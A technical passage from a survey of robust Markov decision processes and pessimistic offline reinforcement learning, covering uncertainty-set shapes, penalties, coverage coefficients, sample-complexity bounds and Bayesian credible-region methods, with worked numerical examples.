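A set can also link all pairs through their combined estimation error. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note that with a lot of data, the smallest confidence regions for the kernel are ellipsoids, which are not rectangular. A rectangular region resembles a box whose corners are the points where all errors are at their limits.

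How much this matters depends on how many estimates affect the return. Suppose 100 independent estimates each have a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. A box that covers all 100 true values with 95% confidence must allow each error to reach about 3.5σ. If the return depends equally on all 100 estimates, the worst total error is 348σ for the box and 112σ for the 95% ellipsoid, which has a radius of 11.2σ. But if the return depends on just one estimate, the ellipsoid allows an error of 11.2σ and the box only 3.5σ. The ellipsoid gives the better bound only when the return depends on more than about ten of the estimates.

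In their 2025 paper on offline reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues derive a set from large deviations theory, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual sample falls as the sample grows. The data are a single trajectory of T transitions. The behaviour policy can be unknown but has to take every action in every state with positive probability. The planner's objective is the average reward per period in the long run, without discounting. In terms of counts, the set consists of the kernels P for which

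Σ n(s,a) · D(s,a) ≤ ρT, with the sum running over all state-action pairs.

Here D(s,a) is the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and P at the pair (s,a), and ρ controls the size of the set. Equivalently, the recorded transitions must be at least e^(−ρT) times as probable under P as under the empirical model.

All pairs share the budget ρT. Suppose the budget is 3 and a treatment has 50 records, none with a complication. Nature can raise the complication rate to 5.8% by using the whole budget on this treatment. Now suppose ten different states each have such a treatment. A rectangular set with a budget of 3 at each pair lets Nature raise all ten rates to 5.8% at once, but with the shared budget it can raise all ten to only 0.6%.

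For any fixed policy, the worst-case average reward over this set is an estimate of the policy's true average reward. Li and colleagues call it a disappointment when the true average reward is below the estimate, and prove that the probability of disappointment falls roughly as e^(−ρT). They also prove that, under a continuity condition, any less conservative estimator based on the same frequencies fails to achieve this rate for at least one possible kernel.

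This optimality result applies to long trajectories and a fixed ρ. The finite-sample bound multiplies e^(−ρT) by a factor that includes (T + 1)^((SA)²). With 100 states, 4 actions and ρ = 0.01, the bound on the probability of disappointment stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until T reaches about 310 million transitions.

With a fixed ρ, the set also does not shrink around the true kernel as records accumulate. More data make the lower bound more certain but leave it well below the true value. A planner satisfied with 95% confidence would want ρ to fall as T grows, but the theorem does not cover that case. Li and colleagues cite work by Bennouna and Van Parys showing that, for one-shot decisions, a variance-based estimator is optimal when the probability of disappointment is allowed to fall more slowly.

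Sets of this kind require the most computation of any in this section, since evaluating even one policy is NP-hard in general. The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues gives two methods for evaluating a policy. One follows the gradient towards worse kernels and adds random noise to avoid getting stuck at a kernel that is only locally the worst. It finds the true worst case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. The other is fast but approximate, and its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular. A further algorithm uses these evaluations to improve the policy, and comes within ε of the optimum after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many iterations. The 2025 paper reports that the exact method remains effective on standard test problems despite its worst-case running time.

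### Are s-rectangular sets less conservative?

An s-rectangular set links the actions within each state and can still be solved by dynamic programming, but a better guarantee from such a set may only reflect its smaller size. In the machine example with two mechanics, the guarantee was 6.16 when their errors added up to at most 0.1, and 5.61 with the larger set that let each error reach 0.1. An (s,a)-rectangular set that allows each mechanic an error of only 0.05 also gives 6.16.

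Ramani's thesis shows that this holds for a family of s-rectangular sets that limit a combined measure of the distances for the actions in each state. The measure can be, for example, the sum of the distances or their maximum, and the maximum gives an (s,a)-rectangular set. For any set in the family, there is an (s,a)-rectangular set with different radii whose optimal robust value is at least as high, and the converse is also true. If the distance is convex and satisfies a mild continuity condition, some (s,a)-rectangular set gives exactly the same optimal value. We therefore cannot conclude from the value alone that one type of set is more conservative, unless something else determines the radii.

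In a data-driven problem, the required confidence level determines the sizes of the sets. Ramani finds that under the thesis's finite-sample guarantee, the (s,a)-rectangular sets are the least conservative in the family. The machine example shows how this can happen. If the data support an error limit of 0.1 for each mechanic, the s-rectangular set, which limits the sum of the errors, needs a limit of 0.2 to include the case in which both errors are 0.1. It then also includes the case in which one error is 0.2 and the other is zero. The planner can avoid a loss here by choosing between the mechanics at random, which guarantees 5.61 under either set. If one mechanic were clearly better, the planner would want to hire that one every time, and the s-rectangular set would give the lower guarantee.

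The comparison can change if the planner derives the limit on the sum directly. For two independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, separate limits that hold together with 95% probability are 2.24σ each and add up to 4.47σ. The sum of the two absolute errors stays below 3.16σ with the same probability, because the two errors are rarely large at once. If the actions are equally good, mixing them evenly reduces the worst average error to 1.58σ, compared with 2.24σ for the (s,a)-rectangular set. If one action is much better than the other, the planner has to rely on it alone and allow for an error of 3.16σ.

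## Why the policy is cautious where data is scarce

A robust policy tends to avoid actions that are rare in the dataset. For an (s,a)-rectangular set that uses the L1 distance, we can calculate how strong this tendency is and what else it depends on.

Let ψ be the radius at a state-action pair and V(s′) the robust value of the next state s′, including any reward that depends on s′. As explained earlier, Nature can move a total probability of at most ψ/2. Each unit that it moves lowers the expected value by at most the spread of V, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Therefore

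Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) − min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ≤ (ψ/2) · (max V − min V).

The two sides are equal if the best next state has an estimated probability of at least ψ/2, as with the formula of Kumar and colleagues. In *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2023) compute the exact worst case with a dual formula, which implies the same bound.

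The loss depends only on differences in value between next states, so raising the value of every next state by 100 would leave it unchanged. For a given spread in those values, the bound on the loss shrinks like 1/√n, as ψ does, so an action with a hundredth of the records can lose ten times as much.

### Two actions with unequal records

Suppose a problem has 4 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05. From the current state, either action leads to a state worth 10 if it succeeds and to a state worth 0, the lowest value of any state, if it fails. Action A succeeded in 500 of 1,000 recorded tries and action B in 6 of 10.

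The usual radius formula, ψ = √(15.7/n), gives 0.125 for A and 1.25 for B. A's success probability can therefore fall by at most 0.063, which makes its worst-case value about 4.4. The limit for B is 0.63, which exceeds its estimated success probability of 0.6, so that probability can fall to 0 and B's worst-case value is 0. A planner who trusts the empirical model picks B for its estimated value of 6, while the robust planner picks A.

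The next table keeps B's success rate at 60% and varies the number of records.

| Records of B | Radius ψ | Largest shift in probability | Worst-case value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 149 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 5.4 |

B overtakes A at about 149 records. It needs fewer records than A because its higher success rate makes up for its larger radius.

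### Losses over many periods

In a sequential problem, a policy incurs such a loss every time it reaches an uncertain state-action pair. Let b(s,a) be γ times the left-hand side of the inequality above, with V the robust value of the policy. The robust Bellman equation for that policy is then the ordinary Bellman equation of the empirical model, except that the reward at each pair is lower by b(s,a). It follows that

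robust value = value in the empirical model − expected sum of γᵗ · b(s_t,a_t) over all periods t,

where the expectation follows the policy's path in the empirical model.

Suppose one of the four states is a running machine that earns 1 per period, and that the machine kept running in 98% of 1,000 records. A broken machine never earns again. With γ = 0.9, a running machine is worth 8.47 in the empirical model and 5.73 in the worst case. The worst case lowers the value by 0.32 for each discounted period of running, and the empirical model predicts 8.47 such periods, which gives the difference of 2.74.

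With γ = 0.99 and the same data, the two values are 33.6 and 10.9, so the loss grows from a third of the estimated value to two thirds. A longer horizon adds periods in which to lose value and increases the difference in value between a running machine and a broken one.

When all the actions in a state have few records, the state has a low robust value. This also lowers the value of any action that leads there, even one with thousands of records.

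### Do robust policies stay near the data?

Robust policies stay near the data in many cases, but not always, because the loss depends on the spread of values as well as the number of records, and the immediate reward also matters.

If all possible next states have the same value, the spread is zero and having no records doesn't lower an action's worst-case value. In a task with a fixed end, this is true of every action in the last period, because no later rewards remain. A known immediate reward can also outweigh the loss from missing records. Suppose the example had a third action that nobody has tried but that gives an immediate reward of 5. Its worst-case value is at least 5, so the robust planner chooses it over both A and B.

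Wang and Zou rule this out by treating rewards as unknown. They give each unrecorded state-action pair a reward of zero, which is the lowest possible in their setting because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If rewards instead lay between −1 and 0, zero would be the highest possible reward, and the same rule would bias the policy toward untried actions.

When the dataset has no records of any action in some state, every action there has the same worst case, apart from differences in known rewards. The robust policy's choice in that state may then be arbitrary. Ties can also occur in recorded states. With 6 successes in 10 tries, B has a worst-case value of 0, the same as an action with no records and no immediate reward. Wang and Zou therefore make one of their algorithms break ties in favour of recorded actions. This rule can't break ties in a state with no records.

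A robust policy does not have to resemble the behaviour policy. If B had 90 successes in 150 tries, the robust planner would choose it even though the behaviour policy took A 87% of the time. The planner's caution about an action depends on how many records it has, and in a large dataset even an action taken less often may have plenty.

A robust policy can also have good reason to avoid an action that appears often in the data. Suppose a safety driver always takes over, and the recording stops, when a test car gets too close to an obstacle. The dataset then has many examples of driving towards obstacles and none of what happens next. A policy that copies the recorded actions may keep driving towards the obstacle. A robust policy assigns the lowest value to the states where the recordings stop, so it turns away earlier if it has a better option. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement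 Learning* (2023) proves, under certain regularity conditions, that pessimistic methods favour whole trajectories that stay within the data. The paper points out that choosing recorded actions one step at a time does not generally achieve this, and gives interrupted recordings as an example.

### Penalties instead of sets

Many offline methods produce similar caution without an uncertainty set. They plan on the empirical model but subtract a lower-confidence-bound penalty, which is larger for pairs with fewer records. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a general version. In discounted form, the value of an action is

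Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) − b(s,a),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the estimate, at all pairs at once and with high probability. The computed value of the resulting policy is then a lower bound on its true value.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a penalty proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√n), where 1/(1 − γ) is the highest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty based on the variance of the next state's value under the empirical model. The main term of this penalty is proportional to √(variance/n), and a smaller term proportional to 1/n covers cases in which the observed variance is misleadingly low.

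Wang and Zou show that robust value iteration has the same form, with b(s,a) equal to the value that Nature can remove. An (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore one way to produce a penalty. Russel and Petrik, in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, likewise describe such sets as roughly a "principled regularization". The distance measure determines which penalty results:

| Uncertainty set | Value removed | Similar penalty |
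|---|---|---|
| L1 | At most γ · (ψ/2) · spread | Rashidinejad and colleagues |
| Chi-squared, divided by p̂ | At most γ · √(radius · variance) | Li, Shi and colleagues |

An L1 set lowers the value by exactly the amount of a count-based penalty if the spread equals the highest possible return, the constants agree, and the best state has enough probability to supply the full shift. A chi-squared set with a radius proportional to 1/n lowers the value by an amount with the same form as the main term of the variance-based penalty, as long as no probability reaches zero.

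Outside these conditions, the two approaches can give quite different results. Suppose failure in the example leads to a state worth 4 instead of 0, and no state is worth less than 4. B's estimated value is now 7.6. Nature can at worst make B fail every time, so the L1 set gives B a value of 4. A count-based penalty calibrated to a range of 10 subtracts 6.3 and leaves 1.3, which is less than any next state is worth. Such a penalty also lowers the value of a rarely recorded action even when all its next states are worth the same. "Staying near the data" therefore describes count-based penalties better than uncertainty sets.

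Penalties have the advantage that they can be smaller. An L1 confidence region has to limit the error for every possible V, which introduces the factor 2^S into its radius. A penalty only has to cover the functions V that the algorithm computes. For a single fixed V in the earlier problem with 100 states and 4 actions, the logarithm in Hoeffding's inequality is 9.7 instead of 78.3, so the penalty reaches a given size with about an eighth of the records.

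V depends on the same data, so it isn't fixed in advance. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by using different records in each pass of value iteration. With a million records and γ = 0.9, they would split the data into about 139 parts, although they say that practical applications do not need the split. Li, Shi and colleagues instead prove that an algorithm can reuse all the records in every pass. Some uncertainty sets can achieve a similar saving if they need not contain the true kernel, as the next section explains.

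The two approaches can perform similarly in practice. Wang and Zou compared a robust method with the penalty method of Li, Shi and colleagues and with planning on the empirical model. They used randomly generated problems with 30 states and 20 actions, and a small task of crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Averaged over ten runs, the robust and penalty methods approached the optimal policy at similar rates as the dataset grew. Planning on the empirical model improved much more slowly with added data and sometimes settled on a worse policy.

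### The same sets used optimistically

A planner who can still collect data has a reason to be optimistic where data is scarce. UCRL2, an exploration algorithm that Jaksch and coauthors published in 2010, builds confidence regions for the transition kernel and plans with the most favourable kernel in them. In the example with values of 0 and 10, A's best-case value is 5.6 and B's is 10, so an optimistic planner tries B. If B is poor, the new data lower its best-case value and the planner goes back to A.

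Jin and colleagues describe their penalty as the bonus from exploration algorithms with the sign reversed. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that planning optimistically over separate confidence sets for each state-action pair is equivalent to adding a bonus in the Bellman equation. The relation between robust sets and penalties is the pessimistic version of this result.

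Optimism works in exploration because trying an uncertain action produces the data needed to correct a mistake. When the dataset is fixed, no new data arrives, so an optimistic planner would keep choosing B however poor it was.

### Why one well-recorded policy is enough

Caution would be of little use if it required good records of every action. In fact it is enough for the dataset to cover one good policy. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient. For a policy π, let

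d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), with the sum running over all periods t,

be the share of discounted time that π spends at the pair (s,a). Let μ(s,a) be the probability that a record in the dataset comes from that pair. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a).

The coefficient is 1 if the records have the same distribution as π's visits. It is at least 20 if π spends 20% of its discounted time at a state-action pair that supplies 1% of the records, and it is infinite if π uses a pair that the behaviour policy never visits.

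Let π* be an optimal deterministic policy. Suppose that the true kernel is in the uncertainty set, or that the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors. As shown earlier, the robust policy's loss is then at most the true value of π* minus its robust value. The same argument works for penalties, and Jin and colleagues bound this difference by twice the penalties that π* would collect along its own path. The factor of two arises because the estimate for π* may already be too low by the size of the penalty before the planner subtracts the penalty.

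This bound depends only on the records of state-action pairs that π* visits. Other actions may have few records and misleadingly good recorded outcomes, but the penalty prevents the planner from overvaluing them.

Now suppose the penalty is k/√n(s,a) and the dataset has N records. A pair then has about N·μ(s,a) records, which is at least N·d*(s,a)/C, where d* and C refer to π*. Ignoring random variation in the counts,

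loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · Σ d*(s,a) · k/√n(s,a)
≤ (2k/(1 − γ)) · √(C/N) · Σ √d*(s,a)
≤ (2k/(1 − γ)) · √(SC/N).

The last step relies on π* taking one action per state. The shares of time it spends in the S states add up to 1, so their square roots add up to at most √S.

Without a penalty, a policy can choose badly even when the data cover the best action well. Rashidinejad and colleagues study a single-decision problem where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best action accounts for at least 91% of the records. For every dataset size N of 500 or more, they construct a case in which choosing the action with the highest average observed reward has an expected loss of almost 0.3. The cause is again the optimizer's curse. In the same setting, the penalised choice has an expected loss of order √((log N)/N) if the number of actions is fixed.

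The comparison policy doesn't have to be optimal. If the optimal policy has an infinite coefficient but the data cover a slightly worse policy well, the guarantee holds relative to the slightly worse policy. The planner doesn't need to know which policy that is.

C depends only on the largest ratio, so it can make a dataset look worse than it is. If π* spends 0.1% of its time at a pair that supplies 0.001% of the records, C is at least 100, even if the other pairs are well recorded. But in the first line of the bound, this pair contributes less than half as much as a pair that takes up half of π*'s time and supplies half the records. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, therefore keep the sum over pairs in their bound instead of replacing every ratio with the largest. They also weight each pair by the variance of the reward and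 the next state's value, so an action whose outcome is certain adds nothing to the main term.

Li, Shi and colleagues make a smaller adjustment by capping d*(s,a) at 1/S. A state where the policy spends half its time then need not supply close to half the records.

### How many records any method needs

A minimax lower bound gives the amount of data below which every method must fail on some problem. Li, Shi and colleagues construct two MDPs that are hard to tell apart from the records but call for different policies. With rewards between 0 and 1, any method has a loss above ε with probability at least 1/8 in one of the two MDPs if

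N ≤ c · S·C / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Here c is a numerical constant and C is the adjusted coefficient. The bound requires γ to be at least 2/3, C to be at least 8γ/S, and ε to be at most 1/(42(1 − γ)).

Halving the permitted loss therefore requires four times as many records. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a thousand times as many for the same ε, but only ten times as many if the permitted loss is a fixed fraction of the highest possible return. The number of actions does not appear in the bound, but it often affects C. If the behaviour policy chooses among 20 actions uniformly at random, only a twentieth of the records from each state contain the action that π* would choose there.

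Li, Shi and colleagues prove that their variance-based penalty needs only this many records, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This holds for every level of accuracy, whereas several earlier methods were optimal only for very large datasets. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the requirement grows, but with the constants that the paper gives as sufficient, the upper bound is about 76 billion times the lower bound, even before the logarithm is included. These constants are deliberately conservative, but they make the theorem useless for deciding whether a particular dataset is large enough.

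*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same two bounds and notes their surprising implication that the planner can find a good policy with far too little data to estimate the whole transition kernel. The kernel has on the order of S²A entries, but the planner needs reasonable estimates only for the state-action pairs that a good policy visits.

The problem is easier when the data come from an optimal policy. In the lower bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the part of the loss that falls as 1/√N is proportional to √(C − 1), where C is the unadjusted coefficient. This part disappears when C is 1, leaving a term proportional to S/N. Copying the recorded actions also works well in this case. With a single state, copying works even for somewhat larger C. If the best action supplies more than half the records, the probability that the most frequent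 action is wrong falls exponentially with N. A penalised choice behaves the same way if its penalty is extremely large. With several states, however, the best action can have more than half the records overall but still be in the minority in some states, where copying the most frequent action can go wrong however much data there is.

### When caution has no advantage

A method that matches a minimax lower bound is not necessarily better than the alternatives. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for single decisions with a finite number of actions, rules that add a confidence term to the observed average, subtract it or leave it out are all minimax optimal. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also obtains the same sample complexity for a pessimistic algorithm as for planning on the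 empirical model.

These results are consistent with the failure of the empirical model described above because they allow a different range of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues limit C, which guarantees that the best action has a reasonable share of the records. Without that limit, the worst problems include those in which the best action has hardly any records. Caution does not help there and may lead the planner away from the best action. To justify pessimism, Xiao and colleagues introduce a different criterion, which accounts for how hard the optimal value is to predict in each problem.

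Whether caution helps therefore depends partly on who produced the data. Experienced doctors probably use good treatments often, so their data are likely to cover a good policy well. If the behaviour policy was poor, the best action may be one it rarely took.

A planner who cares about average performance may also prefer the action with fewer records. With a uniform prior on each success rate in the original example, the posterior probability that B is better than A is about 73%, and B's expected value is 5.8, against 5.0 for A. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that taking the action with the highest posterior expected reward does at least as well, averaged over the prior and the data, as any other policy, including a pessimistic one. On that criterion the planner should choose B, although its worst-case value is 0.

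## Ways to keep the guarantee with less caution

A planner can often guarantee a higher return from the same data. A confidence region contains the true kernel with high probability, so the robust value is a lower bound on the return for every policy at once. But the planner deploys only one policy, and a lower bound for that policy requires a much weaker condition than the set containing the true kernel.

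### What a lower bound requires

Let π be the robust policy, V̂ its robust value function and V its true value function, and suppose that rewards depend only on the state and action. Petrik and Russell's paper proves that V̂ is at most V in every state if, at each pair (s,a) that π uses,

min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′)V̂(s′) ≤ Σ P*(s′ | s,a)V̂(s′).

To see why, suppose V̂ exceeds V somewhere, and let c be the largest excess at any state. By the inequality, V̂ at that state is at most the reward plus γ times the true expectation of V̂ at the next state. That expectation exceeds the true expectation of V by at most c, so the excess is at most γc, which contradicts the excess being c because γ < 1.

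If U(s,a) contains the true distribution, the inequality holds for any function in place of V̂. The proof uses the inequality only for V̂, so the set can exclude the true distribution and still give a valid bound.

The earlier example from Lobo and colleagues shows that a bound can be likely to hold even when the uncertainty set almost certainly excludes the true distribution. A transition leads to one of two good states, each worth 0.25, or to a bad state worth −1, and the posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). A set containing only one distribution, which gives the bad state a probability of 7.7%, has a robust value of 0.15, however that distribution splits the remaining probability between the good states. This bound is valid whenever the true probability of the bad state is at most 7.7%, which has a posterior probability of 80%.

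The exact percentile value for δ = 0.2 is 0.15. The credible region at the same confidence level, which has an L1 radius of 0.277, guarantees only 0.025 because its worst case raises the probability of the bad state from 5% to about 18%. Under the posterior, the true probability has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 18%, so a bound intended to hold with 80% probability holds with about 98%.

This argument relies on the Bayesian reading, in which the dataset, and therefore V̂, is fixed. For this reason, most of the methods that follow are Bayesian, and their guarantees depend on the prior.

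### Credible regions

Even a set that contains the true kernel can be smaller if the planner has a prior. Petrik and Russell build a credible region at each state-action pair from posterior samples:

1. Draw many kernels from the posterior. Their experiments used 1,000 samples for each pair.
2. Average the sampled distributions to get the centre of the set.
3. Compute the L1 distance of each sample from the centre.
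4. Set the radius so that only a share δ/(SA) of the samples lies farther away.

In the earlier example with three states and ten recorded transitions, a uniform prior gives a Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior and a credible radius of about 0.62, compared with 1.05 from the usual formula. If the third state is worth 1 and the others 0, the worst-case value rises from 0 to 0.15, compared with a true value of 0.5.

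Observations after deployment can shrink a credible region further. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes an aircraft that at first assumes the worst of several known types of threat. As observations make some types implausible, the aircraft rules them out and plans with smaller uncertainty sets. A planner limited to a fixed dataset has to reduce its caution before deployment.

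### Fitting the set to the value function

Petrik and Russell go further with an algorithm called RSVF, short for "robustification with sensible value functions". It drops the requirement that the set contain the true kernel and aims only to satisfy the inequality for V̂. The difficulty is that V̂ depends on the set, while the set the planner needs depends on V̂. RSVF gets around this by keeping a list of candidate value functions:

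1. Put an initial guess for the value function on the list.
2. For each state-action pair and each function v on the list, use the posterior samples to find the level g(v) that the true expected value of v reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
3. At each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every v on the list, at least one distribution under which the expected value of v is at most g(v). This is a linear program.
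4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets to get a policy and its robust value function.
5. Check whether the sets also meet the condition in step 3 for the new value function. If they do, stop. Otherwise add the function to the list and return to step 2.

While the list has only one function, the smallest ball is a single distribution, so the first pass solves an ordinary MDP with a pessimistic kernel. In the three-state example, that distribution gives the third state a probability of 0.22, whereas the lowest probability for that state in the credible region is 0.15.

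If RSVF stops, its robust value is a valid lower bound with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. But RSVF may never stop, because each new set can produce a value function that the set does not cover. To ensure that it stops, the planner can limit the number of passes and use credible regions at the state-action pairs that still fail the check.

The first experiment used a single Bellman update, the earlier transition to five possible states, with state values fixed from 1 to 5. At a nominal confidence of 95%, the bounds from confidence and credible regions never failed, while RSVF's failed in about 5% of datasets, as intended. RSVF also gave the tightest bounds of the robust methods. The posterior mean gave an even closer estimate than RSVF but no useful guarantee.

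An inventory variant used an informative prior. Demand was normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, whose prior had a mean of 3. Credible regions were much tighter than confidence regions here, and RSVF improved on the credible regions.

The next two experiments used complete MDPs. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, a swimmer in a river with a current chooses a direction at each step. With an uninformative prior, credible regions improved only slightly on confidence regions, but RSVF gave a considerably tighter bound. In the other problem, a manager decides in each period whether to apply a treatment that slows a population's growth. The state is a noisy population estimate, rounded to one of 20 levels. RSVF again gave the tightest bound.

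No robust method's bound ever failed in either MDP, although the nominal confidence was 95% in RiverSwim and 90% in the population problem. If the true failure rate in RiverSwim were 5%, the chance of seeing no failure in its 100 simulated datasets would be 0.6%, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. One likely reason is that the union bound divides δ among all state-action pairs, although the policy uses only one action in each state. Also, an overestimate at one pair need not invalidate the bound on the total return, since underestimates at other pairs can offset it.

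These experiments compare the guaranteed return with the true return of the best policy, so they mainly measure how tight the guarantee is. A tighter guarantee does not always come with a better policy. If a method raises the worst-case value of every action by the same amount, the planner still chooses the same actions.

### Changing the shape of the set

Behzadian and colleagues still require the set to contain the true kernel but change the set's shape. They prove that the robust value falls short of the best percentile value by at most the largest span of any state-action pair's set, divided by 1 − γ. The span is the greatest difference in expected value between two distributions in that pair's set. A set can have a large volume but a small span if it is wide only in directions that barely affect the return.

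Their method gives the next states different weights, as in the weighted L1 sets described earlier. It first solves the MDP with the posterior mean kernel to get approximate values. For the L∞ distance, it makes each weight proportional to how far the state's value is from the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. For L1, it uses the cube root of the distance from the median value. It then recomputes the radius so that the reshaped set still holds the required posterior probability.

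For the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, the paper reports that reshaping raises the guarantee from −0.06 to 0.16. The 0.16 must be slightly too high, since no valid guarantee can exceed the exact percentile value of 0.15. An improvement is still plausible, because errors in how probability is split between the two equally good states no longer account for much of the radius.

The next table shows results for L1 sets at 95% confidence. Each number is the gap between the guaranteed return and the optimal return in the mean model, divided by the absolute value of that optimal return.

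| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Optimised weights reduced the gap by an average factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian experiments and 1.6 in the frequentist ones, though the frequentist gains were small in three of the five problems. The frequentist theorems require weights that do not depend on the data used to set the radius, so a planner who wants the full guarantee needs to choose the weights from separate data.

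### Using the posterior quantile directly

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit set. They replace the minimum in the robust Bellman equation with a quantile:

V(s) = max over a of VaR_α [ Σ P̃(s′ | s,a) · ( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ) ].

Here P̃ is a random kernel from the posterior, and VaR_α, the value at risk, is the α-quantile of the expression in brackets. In each pass, the algorithm computes each action's expected value under every sampled kernel and takes the α-quantile of that action's values. It then picks the action with the highest quantile. In the three-outcome example, this gives the percentile value itself.

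This is the same kind of quantile that RSVF uses, but the algorithm recomputes it for the current value function in every pass and never builds a ball. The iteration converges for the same reason as robust value iteration. Taking a quantile, like taking a minimum, cannot widen the gap between two guesses for V.

With α = δ/S, the result is a lower bound on the policy's true value in every state, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by S is enough because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state. With 100 states and δ = 5%, α is 0.05%, so estimating the quantile takes many thousands of samples.

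If the posterior is normal, the quantile of the expected next value equals its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. That standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n, so the method then works much like the variance-based penalties in the previous section.

The operator also has an equivalent uncertainty set, which changes with the value function. Lobo and colleagues compare its size with that of a credible region when data are plentiful and the posterior is approximately normal. In at least one direction, the credible region is wider by a factor of

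√(χ²) / z,

where χ² is the (1 − α)-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom and z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. With α = 5%, the factor is 1.9 for 5 states and 6.7 for 100. It grows like √S because a credible region has to cover errors in all directions at once.

Each policy's score was the 5th percentile of its expected return over posterior kernels that the planner had not used, so the experiments tested the policies themselves as well as the bounds. The "soft-robust" method in the table maximises the average return over the posterior and gives no worst-case guarantee.

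| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk operator | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, optimised L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Confidence region | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −6,933 |

The operator's advantage over credible regions was clear in population growth but negligible in RiverSwim. Optimised weights nearly eliminated this advantage in the inventory problem. When the criterion was the 30th percentile instead of the 5th, the soft-robust method did better than the operator in RiverSwim and population growth, as expected, since the planner then needs less protection against bad kernels.

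The operator still takes a low quantile at every state-action pair separately, so it is overly cautious, as rectangular sets are, and optimises only a lower bound on the percentile criterion. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) puts robust MDPs and the percentile criterion in one framework, in which the planner applies a risk measure to the expected returns under different kernels. In this framework, the kernel is either drawn once and kept fixed, as in the percentile criterion, or redrawn over time.

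### Fewer records with a smaller set

Wang and Zou ask how many records a robust planner needs to come within ε of a good policy. They compare two (s,a)-rectangular sets. The first uses total variation, with a radius of order √(S/n(s,a)), and contains the true kernel with high probability. It needs on the order of

S²C / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

records, ignoring logarithmic factors, where C is the capped concentrability coefficient. The other uses the chi-squared distance with a radius of order 1/n(s,a) and need not contain the true kernel. It needs on the order of

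SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

records, which matches the minimax lower bound. The saving is a factor of S/(1 − γ), or 1,000 with 100 states and γ = 0.9, before constants.

To explain the difference, the proof splits the robust policy's loss into two parts:

loss = (true value of π* − robust value) + (robust value − true value of the robust policy).

If the set contains the true kernel, the second part cannot be positive. But containing it requires a large set, which lowers the robust value and so increases the first part. With a smaller set, the robust value may exceed the policy's true value, but only slightly, because taking the worst case over the set offsets most of the estimation error that may inflate the value in the empirical model.

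The chi-squared distance suits this purpose because, with a radius of order 1/n, it lowers an action's value by about √(variance/n), which has the same form as the estimation error of an average. The reduction has no factor of √S because the set does not have to cover every possible value function. The remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from using the variance instead of the full range of values. The variance in a single step can be as high as order 1/(1 − γ)², but its average along a policy's path is only of order 1/(1 − γ) because the total return is bounded.

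The better result holds only if the dataset has at least on the order of

1 / ((1 − γ) · S · C · μ_min²)

records, where μ_min is the smallest positive probability with which any pair appears in the data. This condition can matter more than the main bound. Suppose S = 100, C = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and the rarest recorded pair supplies 0.001% of the records. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main bound asks for a million records and the extra condition for 100 million. The rare pair counts even if no good policy uses it, whereas a pair that never appears does not count. This suggests that the condition reflects the method of proof more than a real need for data.

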